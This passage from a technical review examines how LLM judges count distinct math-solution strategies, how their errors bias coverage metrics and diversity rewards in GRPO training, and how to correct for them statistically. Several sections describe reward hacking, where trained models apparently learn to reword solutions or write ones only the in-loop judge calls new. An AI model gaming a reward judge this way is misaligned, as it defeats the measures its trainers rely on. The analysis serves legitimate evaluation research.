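The base model has the highest coverage with either judge, by at least 0.42 with GPT-5.2 and 0.34 with Claude. This result also holds when training is repeated. Lee and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds, and average coverage ranged from 1.61 to 1.75, with standard deviations between 0.09 and 0.14. The base model's coverage is more than four standard deviations above each average. Their other main conclusion, that no diversity reward clearly preserved coverage better than GRPO, also holds with either judge.

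The order of the four trained versions changes with the judge, so the first column alone is not a sound basis for choosing among these training methods. DIVER-ED has the highest coverage of the four with GPT-5.2 and the lowest with Claude, and four of the six comparisons between trained versions reverse. DIVER-TD looks much worse than GRPO with GPT-5.2 (a gap of 0.27) but about the same with Claude (0.04). The average gap between these two over the three seeds was 0.09.

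The size of the loss is uncertain too. Coverage fell by 22% from the base model to GRPO with GPT-5.2, but by 16% with Claude. This matters more for the larger Qwen2.5-7B, where GPT-5.2 found a drop from 1.956 to 1.761, or 0.195. On the smaller model, switching to Claude reduced the drop by 0.178. If it did the same for the larger one, almost nothing would be left. (The three versions of the larger model trained with diversity rewards fell by about 0.4, which leaves more room for error.)

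Agreement between the judges doesn't rule out a shared error. With N = 16, each extra percentage point in the chance of wrongly counting a solution as a separate strategy adds 0.16 to coverage. If this error rate were 3.2 percentage points higher for the base model's solutions than for GRPO's, it would produce the whole drop in coverage that GPT-5.2 found. A difference of 2.1 points would produce the drop that Claude found. A test on 80 pairs is far too small to detect such differences.

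Judging errors may inflate the base model's strategy count more than the GRPO version's, because a judge can mistake faulty steps for new methods, as Sun and colleagues' judge did. The base model is less accurate, so its solutions probably contain more faulty steps, even when the final answer is right. Recounting its strategies without the faulty solutions would show whether this explains much of the drop. Until then, there is good evidence that coverage falls, but not of how much.

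### Errors that depend on the model

If a judge makes errors at the same rates for two models, the formula for pairs preserves the order of their shares of "different" pairs but multiplies the gap between them by 1 − s − m. If s and m are both 15%, the factor is 0.70, so a true gap of 10 percentage points appears as 7.

Strategy counts are less predictable, even with equal error rates. With the earlier 2% rate of false matches and no false splits, a model that solves a problem fifteen ways by casework and once by the bijection has only 15 pairs that could join its two strategies, and its average count is 1.74. A model that divides its 16 solutions evenly between two strategies has 64 such pairs and averages 1.27. Even a model with three strategies, used five, five and six times, averages only 1.78. Linking solutions through chains of "same" verdicts therefore lowers the count more when a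 model uses its strategies evenly, so equal error rates don't guarantee a correct ranking.

A judge can rank two models in the wrong order if its error rates differ between them. Suppose 10% of model X's solution pairs and 15% of model Y's use different strategies, and the judge recognises 85% of these differences for both models. But X varies its wording more, so the judge wrongly labels 15% of X's same-strategy pairs as different, compared with 5% of Y's. The measured share of differing pairs is then 22% for X (0.085 + 0.135) and 17% for Y (0.1275 + 0.0425), which makes X look more varied than Y. Collecting more solutions would make this wrong result look more certain.

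Judges vary this much on other tasks. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had LLM judges decide whether answers to exam questions were correct, and calculated Youden's J for each model whose answers they judged. J is one minus the sum of the two error rates, which is the shrinking factor above. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than guessing. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a J of 0.53 for Qwen's answers and 0.18 for Gemma 3's.

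In mathematics, the differences in J were smaller and could be due to chance. Even so, the two models differed in accuracy by 4.6 percentage points according to Mistral Large's raw verdicts, while the true gap was 0.3 points in the other direction. Marking an answer right or wrong is a different task from comparing strategies, so these figures show only that the same judge and prompt can produce quite different error rates for two models.

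The judge swap on Qwen2.5-3B suggests that something similar happens with strategies, since Claude's count minus GPT-5.2's ranges from −0.17 to +0.24 across the five versions. The largest positive difference is for DIVER-TD, which was trained to vary its text, so Claude may have mistaken some of that variation for new strategies. But GPT-5.2 may instead have merged distinct strategies, and Claude counted fewer strategies than GPT-5.2 for DIVER-ED, which was trained to vary its equations. Human labels on solutions from each version could show which judge erred, but the existing labels are for solutions from three other models.

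### Four models against a human collection

All four models in the study by Yang and colleagues had fewer strategies than the 217 in the human collection. The table gives the gaps with their 95% confidence intervals, scaled from per-problem averages to totals.

| Model | Valid strategies | Gap from 217 | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 184 | 33 | 16 to 51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 152 | 65 | 47 to 83 |
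| GPT-5.4 | 151 | 66 | 47 to 86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 110 | 107 | 85 to 130 |

The intervals come from resampling the problems, so they account for chance in which problems were included but not for errors in the strategy labels.

The human check of the AI coders' shared labels gives a rough limit on the label errors. It implied that at most about 111 labels were doubtful, or 28 per model if they are evenly spread. Changing a label adds a strategy to the count if it separates two outputs that had shared a family, removes one if it joins two families, and otherwise leaves the count the same.

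Even if correcting each of the 28 doubtful labels added a strategy, GPT-5.4 would reach 179, DeepSeek 180 and Claude 138, all well short of the human total of 217. Gemini would reach 212. The human total is also uncertain. The human coders initially disagreed on 12 possible strategies over 30 problems, equivalent to 32 over all 80, though they settled these disagreements by discussion. Label error could plausibly explain most of Gemini's gap, but only if nearly all the errors were in the same direction. The other three gaps are too large for label error to explain.

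Random label errors also can't explain the larger differences between models. If 28 labels per model each raised or lowered the count by one at random, the difference between two models would have a standard deviation of about 7.5. Gemini leads DeepSeek by 32 strategies, and GPT-5.4 leads Claude by 41. Label errors could produce gaps this large only if they systematically favoured one model over another. That is conceivable because the AI coders came from the same families as two of the models, though people settled the coders' disagreements.

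DeepSeek leads GPT-5.4 by only one strategy, 152 to 151, which is too small a gap to rank them. GPT-5.4's two solutions to the hexagon problem count as two strategies, but a careful coder could merge them, which would probably lower its total to 150. If the coders had instead counted its inclusion–exclusion solution to the cubes problem as a new strategy, its total might have risen to 152, tying DeepSeek.

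Claude's count is low partly because it repeated strategies and partly because it failed to solve some problems. A strategy counts only if it is valid and leads to the right answer. When prompted for several strategies, Claude gave no correct answer on 11 problems, eight of which it had solved when prompted for a single solution. Its 110 strategies therefore come from the other 69 problems, an average of 1.59 each. At that rate, it would have about 128 strategies over all 80 problems. This would still be the lowest total, but roughly 18 of the 41 strategies in the gap between Claude and GPT-5.4 may reflect failure to reach correct answers rather than a narrower range of ideas.

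### More samples from the same models

The human list draws on many contest solvers, but each model had one attempt per problem to list its strategies. To check how much this matters, Yang and colleagues ran the models twice more on 20 of the problems, for which the human list has 55 strategies.

| Model | One run | Two runs | Three runs | On the human list after three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
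| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 46 | 52 | 54 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 35 | 43 | 46 | 38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 42 | 44 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28 | 30 | 33 | 30 |

After three runs, Gemini had found 54 strategies, nearly as many as the 55 on the human list, so its gap in the main comparison may come largely from having only one attempt. But only 39 of its strategies were on the human list, and the other 15 were its own. It still missed 16 strategies that people found. The claim that Gemini misses strategies people find therefore has stronger support than the claim that it finds fewer strategies than people, which depends heavily on the number of runs.

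Repeated runs can also add judging errors. The combined total can only grow, so if a coder wrongly labels a rephrased solution as new, that false strategy stays in the total however many more runs there are. False merges lower the total by leaving out new strategies that later runs produced. More runs therefore reduce the number of strategies missed by bad luck, but they do not bring the total closer to what a perfect judge would count.

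Coverage, by contrast, fixes the number of solutions sampled in advance. A strategy that a model uses in 2% of its correct solutions appears in only 28% of sets of 16. Because cov@16 measures the strategies a user would typically see in 16 correct solutions, not all those the model can use, the strategy's absence from the other sets is not a judging error.

Researchers can measure how much the count depends on the judge by having several judges cluster the same solutions, and how much it depends on the sample by having one judge cluster new solutions from the same model. Retraining the model adds a third source of uncertainty. In the study by Lee and colleagues, DIVER-TD's coverage had a standard deviation of 0.09 between training runs, while replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude changed it by 0.24.

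## What happens when a model is trained to score well on a diversity measure?

When a diversity measure becomes part of the training reward, its errors affect what the model learns as well as what researchers count. Lee and colleagues trained small models with rewards based on wording, equations, embeddings and an LLM judge's verdicts, and none of these rewards clearly preserved strategies better than rewarding correct answers alone. Three other groups report gains from similar rewards, though mostly on different outcome measures.

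### From verdicts to rewards

In GRPO, the model writes several solutions (rollouts) to each problem, often eight, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. A solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the solutions in a group are correct, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem.

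A diversity reward breaks such ties. In their experiments with an LLM judge, Lee and colleagues gave each correct solution a bonus that depends on n, the number of solutions in its strategy group. They tried three formulas. Suppose the model solves the cubes problem eight times by casework, and the judge wrongly puts one of these solutions in its own group:

| Bonus formula | Each solution, grouped correctly | The wrongly separated solution | Each of the other seven |
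|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 0.13 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 1/√n | 0.35 | 1 | 0.38 |
| √(3/(n + 2)) | 0.55 | 1 | 0.58 |

With 1/n, the bonuses in each group add up to 1, so the total is the number of strategies. Two groups of four earn the same total as a group of seven and a group of one. With 1/√n, the bonuses in each group add up to √n, so two groups of four earn 4 and the uneven split earns 3.65. Like coverage, 1/√n therefore favours using strategies evenly. The last formula softens the penalty for large groups because eight rollouts are a small sample.

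GRPO can remove the difference between the formulas when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. When all eight solutions are correct and one is in a group of its own, that solution gets an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38, whichever formula supplied the bonus. The formulas also give identical advantages for any other split into two groups of unequal size, as long as every solution is correct. So if Lee and colleagues kept the standard calculation, their formulas differed less in practice than their definitions suggest.

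Predictable judging errors harm training more than random ones, which mostly add noise because they favour no particular kind of solution. Suppose the judge wrongly puts a casework solution in a group of its own 30% of the time if it uses C's triples (r, b, g), and 5% of the time otherwise. If the solution belongs in a group of eight, its expected bonus under the 1/n formula is 0.39 with the triples and 0.17 without them.

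A new strategy may earn less than this. Suppose the model gets the right answer in 90% of its attempts with casework but only 20% with the bijection, and the bonus counts as much as correctness. The expected reward is 0.9 × 1.39 = 1.25 for casework with triples, 1.05 for ordinary casework, and only 0.2 × 2 = 0.40 for the bijection, even though the judge always labels it as new. Training therefore pushes the model towards rewriting its usual solution. Once triples are common, they no longer differ from the rest of the eight, and some other variation starts to earn the bonus.

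### Rewards for different embeddings, text and equations

DQO rewards a set of solutions according to the determinant of its matrix of embedding similarities. For two solutions with cosine similarity c, the determinant is 1 − c². In the invented distances for the cubes, the two pieces of casework (B and C) have a similarity of 0.80, which gives a determinant of 0.36. The bijection (A) and B have a similarity of 0.85, which gives 0.28. DQO would therefore favour B and C, even though they share a strategy.

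Both versions of DIVER add a bonus to each correct solution. In DIVER-TD, the bonus is larger when the solution's phrasing overlaps less with that of the other solutions. In DIVER-ED, the bonus is the share of the solution's equations that appear in none of the others. A solution that repeats another's casework with new symbols could score well on both.

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B three times with each method, for 100 steps per run on MATH problems. They measured accuracy on OlympiadBench and used GPT-5.2 to count the strategies. The table gives the average over the three runs, and the ranges are standard deviations between runs.

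| Version | Correct in one attempt | Correct at least once in 32 | cov@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15.2% | 60.3% | 2.30 |
| GRPO | 28.4% | 65.1% | 1.71 ± 0.09 |
| DQO | 25.8% | 63.0% | 1.69 ± 0.14 |
| DIVER-TD | 28.8% | 66.5% | 1.61 ± 0.09 |
| DIVER-ED | 29.3% | 65.2% | 1.75 ± 0.12 |

DIVER-ED's lead over GRPO is 0.05, with a margin of error of about 0.25. DIVER-ED might therefore preserve none of the 0.6 strategies lost under GRPO, or as much as half. Three runs are only weak evidence that these rewards have no effect.

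Other runs are no more encouraging. Qwen2.5-7B was trained once with each method, and all three diversity rewards resulted in coverage 0.19 to 0.25 lower than GRPO's. When Lee and colleagues trained the smaller model for 200 steps, DQO kept more coverage than GRPO (1.59 against 1.45) but was less accurate (25.9% against 31.4%). DQO may have preserved more strategies partly because it changed the model less.

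DIVER did increase the quantities it rewarded. To find out where the gain in textual diversity came from, Lee and colleagues split it into three parts. Let p be the share of pairs with the same strategy, and let S and D be the average textual distances for same-strategy and different-strategy pairs. With Δ for a change during training and a bar for an average of the earlier and later values, the gain is

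p̄ΔS + (1 − p̄)ΔD + Δp(S̄ − D̄).

The first term is the gain from same-strategy pairs moving apart, the second is the gain from different-strategy pairs moving apart, and the third is the gain from a change in how many pairs use different strategies. Between steps 25 and 100, the first term accounted for 80.6% of the total gain.

That percentage doesn't show that DIVER varied the text of same-strategy pairs more than that of other pairs. If 80% of pairs share a strategy and every pair becomes more different by the same amount, the first term will be 80% of the gain. The percentage does show that new strategies contributed little, since their direct contribution is in the third term. The equation results are clearer, with equation diversity rising sharply in sets of four solutions that share one strategy but staying fairly stable in sets with two solutions from each of two strategies.

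### Rewarding an LLM judge's verdicts

To reward the number of strategies directly, Lee and colleagues replaced DIVER's bonus with each of the three formulas in turn and trained Qwen2.5-3B on MATH as before. They used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the in-loop judge, which computes the reward, because calling a proprietary model throughout training would have cost too much. They gave it the same clustering instructions as their GPT-5.2 judge. GPT-5.2 then served as a held-out judge, which plays no part in the reward.

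| Version | Correct in one attempt | Correct at least once in 32 | cov@16, held-out GPT-5.2 | cov@16, in-loop Qwen | GPT-5.2 minus Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15.2% | 60.3% | 2.30 | 2.03 | +0.27 |
| GRPO | 27.8% | 64.4% | 1.79 | 1.70 | +0.08 |
| 1/√n | 29.7% | 65.0% | 1.43 | 1.66 | −0.23 |
| √(3/(n + 2)) | 29.4% | 64.3% | 1.50 | 1.79 | −0.29 |
| 1/n | 29.5% | 66.2% | 1.49 | 1.71 | −0.22 |

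All three rewards left the model with fewer strategies than plain GRPO, as counted by GPT-5.2, the held-out judge. With the 1/√n reward, coverage fell 38% from the base model under GPT-5.2, but only 18% under Qwen, the in-loop judge. GPT-5.2 counted more strategies than Qwen did before training and fewer afterwards, and this reversal appeared within the first few steps.

The three judge-reward runs average 1.47, compared with 1.71 for the three GRPO runs in the previous table. Each formula has only one run, but the difference is probably not due to chance, since it is nearly three standard errors given the usual variation between runs.

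Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to write solutions that only the in-loop judge would call different. The numbers fit that conclusion, but the rewards mostly held the in-loop count steady, rather than raising it, while the held-out count dropped. With two of the reward formulas, the count from Qwen, the in-loop judge, was barely higher than its count for GRPO, and with 1/√n it was slightly lower.

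The reversal may also have other causes. Under plain GRPO, which never used Qwen's judgments of strategy, the difference between the judges already shrank from 0.27 to 0.08. Claude Sonnet 5's count for DIVER-TD was also 0.24 above GPT-5.2's, although Claude wasn't used in that training. A reward for varied solutions can apparently make two judges differ this much without the model learning one judge's particular tendencies.

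A third judge could help separate these explanations, but the published Claude counts cover only the surface rewards. If Claude's count for the judge-reward models fell as far as GPT-5.2's, the in-loop judge would probably be mistaken. If it stayed close to Qwen's, GPT-5.2 might be grouping together solutions that really differ. People would still need to read some of the solutions, because two judges can make the same mistake.

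### Three studies that report gains

#### Giving more weight to rare strategies

*Rewarding the Rare* (January 2026) describes a method that multiplies each solution's advantage by 1/f^α, where f is the size of its strategy group and α is between 0 and 1. The judge is a larger model from the same family as the trained one, such as Qwen2.5-72B for Qwen2.5-7B.

Because the method multiplies the advantage, it gives no reward for variety when all eight solutions are correct and every advantage is 0. This removes the incentive for false splits on the easiest problems, but not on harder ones. If four of eight solutions are correct, each correct one starts with an advantage of 1. With α = 1, the four would get 0.25 each if they were grouped together, but one wrongly placed in a group of its own would get 1.

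The weighting also applies to failures. Suppose four correct and three incorrect solutions use casework, and one attempt at the bijection fails. With α = 1, each failed casework solution gets −1/7 and the failed bijection gets −1. Training therefore discourages the unfamiliar strategy most strongly, unless the model already succeeds with it some of the time.

The main results are for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. On AIME, a difficult American math contest, Qwen2.5-7B's average pass@k for k from 1 to 64 was 0.160 after diversity training, compared with 0.116 after GRPO and 0.131 before either. Diversity training also beat GRPO in physics, medicine and an exam of expert-written questions, though sometimes only by a little.

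This is the best favourable evidence because people checked the strategies. The researchers collected human solutions to 20 AIME problems, sorted them into distinct methods, and matched the models' correct solutions to those methods by hand. In 32 attempts per problem, the trained Qwen2.5-7B covered more human methods than the starting model on 4 problems and the same number on 16. On one geometry problem it covered all five methods, compared with two before training. Rewording a solution couldn't raise this count, because the reworded version would match the same method.

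However, the check didn't compare the new method with GRPO, so it doesn't show how much the diversity reward contributed. It also fixed the number of attempts rather than the number of correct solutions. If a model uses a method in 5% of its correct solutions, that method has a 19% chance of appearing among 4 correct solutions and a 46% chance among 12. A model that becomes more accurate can therefore cover more methods even if the share of its correct solutions that use each method stays the same.

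#### Rewarding sets of solutions

Poly-EPO, the method of Orney and colleagues, rewards sets of solutions rather than single solutions. From eight solutions, it forms all 70 sets of four. Each set's score is its share of correct answers multiplied by its number of strategies divided by four. A solution's advantage is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all sets.

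This can reward a failed attempt at a new strategy. If seven casework solutions are correct and one attempt at the bijection is wrong, a set of four with the bijection scores 3/4 × 2/4 = 0.375 and a set without it scores 1 × 1/4 = 0.25. The failed bijection gets an advantage of +0.06. But this still rewards false splits. If all eight solutions are correct casework and the judge wrongly labels one as a different strategy, that solution gets an advantage of +0.125 and the others get −0.02.

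Orney and colleagues found that models in training sometimes stated an answer without working or produced unintelligible text, so their judge has a separate group for spurious outputs. Leaving that group out of the count blocks the crudest ways to earn a diversity reward. This exclusion wouldn't catch valid casework written in unusual notation, because it isn't spurious.

Orney and colleagues used Poly-EPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base, with Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the judge. Poly-EPO improved pass@k by up to 20% on contest problems. The number of strategies among correct solutions rose steadily during training, while under GRPO it began to fall after about 200 steps. The same judge supplied the reward and counted the strategies, so we can't tell from the counts whether the model learned to exploit the judge's errors. Orney and colleagues warn that the method may be open to reward hacking, in which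 a model earns reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

Two other results don't depend on that judge. The trained model's solutions diverged earlier than GRPO's, and its final answers were more varied. Both suggest variety, but solutions that use the same strategy can begin with different words, and varied answers include wrong ones.

#### A classifier trained on human labels

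Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, replaced the LLM judge with a classifier trained on human judgments of whether two responses mean the same thing. Their method, DARLING, multiplies a response's quality score by the share of the other responses that the classifier calls different from it. If all eight responses in a group mean the same thing and the classifier wrongly separates one from the rest, that response's share rises from 0 to 1 before a final rescaling.

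Most of the published gains in diversity are in general instructions and creative writing. After being trained for diversity, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 5.5 distinct responses per prompt on NoveltyBench, a test of varied output, compared with 5.3 before training and 2.1 after GRPO. Its responses also won more quality comparisons. But NoveltyBench's classifier and the one used in training were trained on the same human labels, so the benchmark is not a fully independent check. In one example, a larger trained model recommended the same wallet shop twice for different reasons. Li and colleagues describe the two responses as meaningfully distinct, though someone counting recommendations would call them the same.

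In mathematics, training for diversity reportedly gives higher accuracy and pass@k than GRPO. These results use pass@k as a measure of solution variety, and neither an independent judge nor people counted the strategies.

| Method | Source of the verdicts in training | Gains over GRPO | Outside evidence of more strategies in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting by rarity | Larger LLM of the same family | Higher pass@k | People found more methods on 4 of 20 problems than before training |
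| Poly-EPO | LLM of the same size | Higher pass@k; more strategies by the training judge's count | None |
| DARLING | Classifier trained on human labels | Higher pass@k; more varied, higher-quality writing | None |

### Why the results seem to conflict

Much of the conflict comes from comparing different outcomes. Pass@k can rise without any new strategy. If a model's success rate on a hard problem improves from 1% to 3% per attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts rises from 47% to 86%, even if it uses the same strategy every time. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, the 1/n reward gave a higher pass@32 than GRPO (66.2% against 64.4%) but lower coverage, so reporting only pass@32 would have made it look like a modest success.

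The studies also used different problems. Lee and colleagues measured coverage only on problems that had several workable strategies and that every version of the smaller model solved in at least 16 of 64 attempts. The favourable results come largely from contests where a model may fail most of the time. Exploration could help a model find its first correct solution to a hard problem without helping it keep producing different solutions to an easier one.

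The human check in *Rewarding the Rare* did count strategies, and the trained model never covered fewer than the starting model. Under Lee and colleagues' rewards, coverage fell well below that of the starting model, so different outcomes don't explain everything. Another reason may be that Lee and colleagues started from a base model, whereas the human check used an instruction-tuned model, whose earlier training may already have removed some variety. The extra correct solutions after training could also have hidden a loss in the human check.

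A stronger judge should make fewer errors that a model can exploit, so the 72B judge in *Rewarding the Rare* may have helped. Lee and colleagues don't report how well their Qwen judge agreed with humans, so it is hard to say how weak it was. But judge strength alone probably doesn't explain Poly-EPO's gains, because its judge had only 4 billion parameters.

Model size could matter because a small model may be able to carry out few alternative strategies. Lee and colleagues found some support for this in a separate experiment, where they fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-4B to give three solutions with different strategies and another to write one strategy in three formats. The first copy was 11.7 percentage points more accurate on problems where the model could carry out the alternatives. On 30 problems where it couldn't, the advantage was 3.5 points and could have been due to chance. But Qwen2.5-3B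 had more strategies before training than after, so a lack of ability can't fully explain the loss.

A small model can also learn to give varied answers when the diversity measure is hard to game. Orney and colleagues trained a 1.7B model to find pairs of numbers that satisfy a polynomial equation, and counted any two different pairs as different answers. The model found more than five times as many successful answers when trained with Poly-EPO as with GRPO. Different pairs are not different strategies, but this result suggests that model size isn't the only obstacle.

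The best evidence that the reward formula matters comes from the same study. Orney and colleagues also trained a model with a diversity bonus of (8/n − 1)/7 for each solution, based on the same judge's verdicts. This is the 1/n reward with a different scale and an added constant, but incorrect solutions also receive it. The training judge's strategy count stayed roughly flat with this bonus but rose under Poly-EPO. On contest problems, the base model had overtaken the model trained with the bonus by 32 attempts. Rewarding sets of solutions may therefore work better than adding a bonus to each one. However, without a held-out judge, Poly-EPO's higher count could partly reflect more false splits.

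It may be possible to avoid using judges as a source of reward. Yeo and colleagues increase the reward for uncertain choices in successful solutions and the penalty for confident choices in failed ones, measuring confidence only from the model's own probabilities. Judges found more varied strategies after this training. Because the judges took no part in the training, the model could not learn to exploit their errors, but they could still mistake changes in wording for changes in strategy.

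The negative result therefore covers only one 3B model, one in-loop judge, one training framework and 100 steps on mathematics problems, with a single run for each main formula. It doesn't show that diversity rewards fail in general. Lee and colleagues also tried other values of the constant in the smoothed formula and saw no difference, but they didn't test the judge reward on a larger model, use a set-based reward or use several judges at once. A direct comparison would require training the same model separately with GRPO, the 1/n bonus and Poly-EPO, then having people sort equal numbers of correct solutions from each version by strategy, without knowing which version wrote them.

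## How much disagreement makes a strategy count unusable?

How much disagreement makes a strategy count unusable depends on which way the judge errs and how large a difference the researcher needs to detect, so no single value of kappa can serve as the limit.

### Why a kappa threshold is not enough

The best-known scale for kappa comes from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They called values of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They chose these labels to discuss one example, in which two neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis, and called the divisions "clearly arbitrary".

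Content analysts often use stricter cut-offs for Krippendorff's alpha, requiring at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and at least 0.667 for tentative ones. These cut-offs are usually credited to Klaus Krippendorff. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, presents alpha as a way to tell how far one can trust data "to represent something worthy of analysis". A statistics page from the University of York, *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*, gives no cut-off and says that good agreement depends on what the assessment is for.

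The neurologists' data support the York view. Their kappa is 0.21 for patients from Winnipeg and 0.30 for patients from New Orleans, both "fair" on the scale. Among the 149 Winnipeg patients, one neurologist found 84 certain cases and the other found 44, so changing the neurologist could nearly double the count. Among the 69 New Orleans patients, they found 11 and 8.

Kappa also depends on the number of categories. Yang and colleagues' AI coders chose from a list of categories and had a kappa of 0.805 with 85% agreement. On a balanced set of same-or-different pairs, 85% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.70.

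Even on the same set of pairs, judges with equal kappas can bias a count in opposite directions. Suppose people have labelled 100 pairs "same" and 100 "different". One judge wrongly splits 20 of the "same" pairs and wrongly merges 4 of the "different" pairs, while another wrongly splits 4 and merges 20. Both are right on 176 of the 200 pairs (88%), and both have a kappa of 0.76.

Now let each judge count strategies in two solutions per problem. The average count is 1 plus the share of pairs that the judge calls "different":

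| Pairs that really differ | True average count | Splitting judge | Merging judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.58 | 1.42 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.12 |

If a model mostly repeats one strategy, the merging judge's count is nearly right and the splitting judge's is badly inflated.

### When a gap between two models counts

A better limit starts from the claim the researcher wants to make. A measured gap between two models is the true gap plus the difference between the judge's biases on them. So the gap should count only if

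measured gap > largest plausible difference in bias + margin for sampling error.

For coverage, the useful error rates are per solution and per strategy, because pair rates don't determine a count. Let f be the chance that the judge wrongly puts a solution in a group of its own, and g the chance that it merges a real strategy into another. If K is the true coverage among 16 solutions, then roughly

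bias = 16f − g(K − 1).

The last term has K − 1 because merging always leaves at least one strategy.

Suppose model X has a measured cov@16 of 2.3 and model Y has 1.8, a gap of 0.5. Suppose also that human checks show g is between 5% and 15% for both models, and f is between 1% and some upper limit. The measured gap overstates the true gap most if X has the highest f and lowest g, and Y has the lowest f and highest g. With an upper limit of 2% for f, X's true coverage could be 2.03 and Y's 1.75. The judge would have added 0.27 to X and 0.05 to Y, which accounts for 0.22 of the 0.5 gap.

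For sampling error, take 0.18, which is about twice the standard deviation between GRPO training runs in the study by Lee and colleagues.

| Range for f in both models | Largest difference in bias | With sampling margin | Does a gap of 0.5 count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 0.22 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 1% to 3% | 0.39 | 0.57 | No |
| 1% to 4% | 0.56 | 0.74 | No, judging error alone could produce it |

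The rule is cautious because it assumes that everything goes wrong at once. It also allows for large errors that affect both models equally, because they hardly change the gap. The researcher therefore needs a good measurement of how the error rates differ between the models. Lee and colleagues' base model and GRPO version are 0.52 apart by GPT-5.2's count, but their 80 labelled pairs don't give f or g.

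### What a validation set can establish

A judge that matches 68 of 80 labels has an overall error rate of 15%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 24%. The separate error rates for same-strategy and different-strategy pairs are less certain, because each is estimated from only half of the pairs. If the judge gets 34 of 40 same-strategy pairs right, its false-split rate is also 15%, but the 95% interval is about 7% to 29%.

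Even these intervals are too narrow if the errors cluster by problem. With four pairs per problem and a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, 80 pairs carry about as much information as 42 independent pairs.

The number of pairs needed depends on what "a 2% error rate" means. To show with 95% confidence that a judge's false-split rate is below 2%, one needs:

- 149 same-strategy pairs if the judge makes no errors;
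- 236 if it makes one;
- 313 if it makes two.

Checking the false-merge rate takes the same number of different-strategy pairs, so the minimum is about 300 pairs in all. Planning for the minimum is risky because a judge with a true error rate of 1% would judge 149 pairs without a mistake only 22% of the time.

Measuring a 2% rate to within one percentage point takes about 750 items of each kind. The same calculation applies to f, with solutions as the items. If people check 750 solutions from each of two models, the difference in f has a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points, equivalent to 0.23 in cov@16. That is just about precise enough to judge a cov@16 gap of 0.5, but not one of 0.2.

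However large the sample is, it should cover each model and topic in the comparison, because error rates can differ from one model or topic to another. It should also include solutions from before, during and after training, because training changes how a model writes.

Three topics, two models and three training stages make 18 combinations, and few teams could label 300 pairs for each. A workable compromise is to estimate the main error rates for each model and use small samples to check individual combinations for problems. If the true error rate for one kind of pair were 10%, a sample of 30 such pairs would contain at least one error 96% of the time.

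A balanced set isn't always the best use of labels either. Lee, Zeng and colleagues, whose formula for judging bias appeared earlier, suggest labelling about ten items of each kind as a pilot, then more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. If a judge has low, equal error rates and calls 20% of pairs "different", their rule gives about four same-strategy pairs for every different-strategy pair.

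### Correcting for known error rates

Human labels can also correct the judge's results. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests, works backwards from the error rates. If the judge calls a share p of pairs "different", and its false-split and false-merge rates are s and m, the corrected share is

(p − s)/(1 − s − m).

If p = 22% and both error rates are 15%, the corrected share is 0.07/0.70 = 10%. But with only 40 labelled pairs, the false-split rate could be anywhere from 7% to 29%, so the corrected share could be anywhere from 19% to below zero.

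The judge must do better than chance, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. If it does only slightly better, the denominator is so small that every error is magnified. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also assumes that the labelled sample is independent of the sample it corrects. The most demanding assumption is that s and m are the same in both samples. The proportions of "same" and "different" pairs can differ between the samples, so a deliberately balanced validation set is acceptable.

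*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a close precedent. It used GPT-5.4 to decide whether items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 human-labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs, which assumes constant error rates, and they list this assumption as a limitation. They calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole papers, since pairs from one paper are related. Strategy researchers could resample whole problems in the same way.

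Correcting for a judge's errors can make a comparison worse if the correction wrongly assumes the same error rates for both models. In Fiedler's test on biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval of 19 to 49. With separate error rates for each model, the interval included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, too wide to show which model was more accurate.

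The correction may not be worth making if the judge is mediocre. Lee, Zeng and colleagues compare it with ignoring the judge and averaging the human labels. If s and m are equal, their condition implies that the correction can be more precise only if the judge is right more than about 85.4% of the time, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. None of the seven judges they evaluated on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. A strategy judge that is right 85% of the time would narrowly fail the condition, while one that is right 97% of the time would meet it for almost any mix of pairs.

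### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts with the judge's average over all items, then adds the human average minus the judge's average on a human-labelled subset. Suppose the judge labels 22% of 10,000 pairs "different". On 200 of those pairs, drawn at random, the judge labels 23% "different" and people label 11% "different". The corrected share is 22% + 11% − 23% = 10%.

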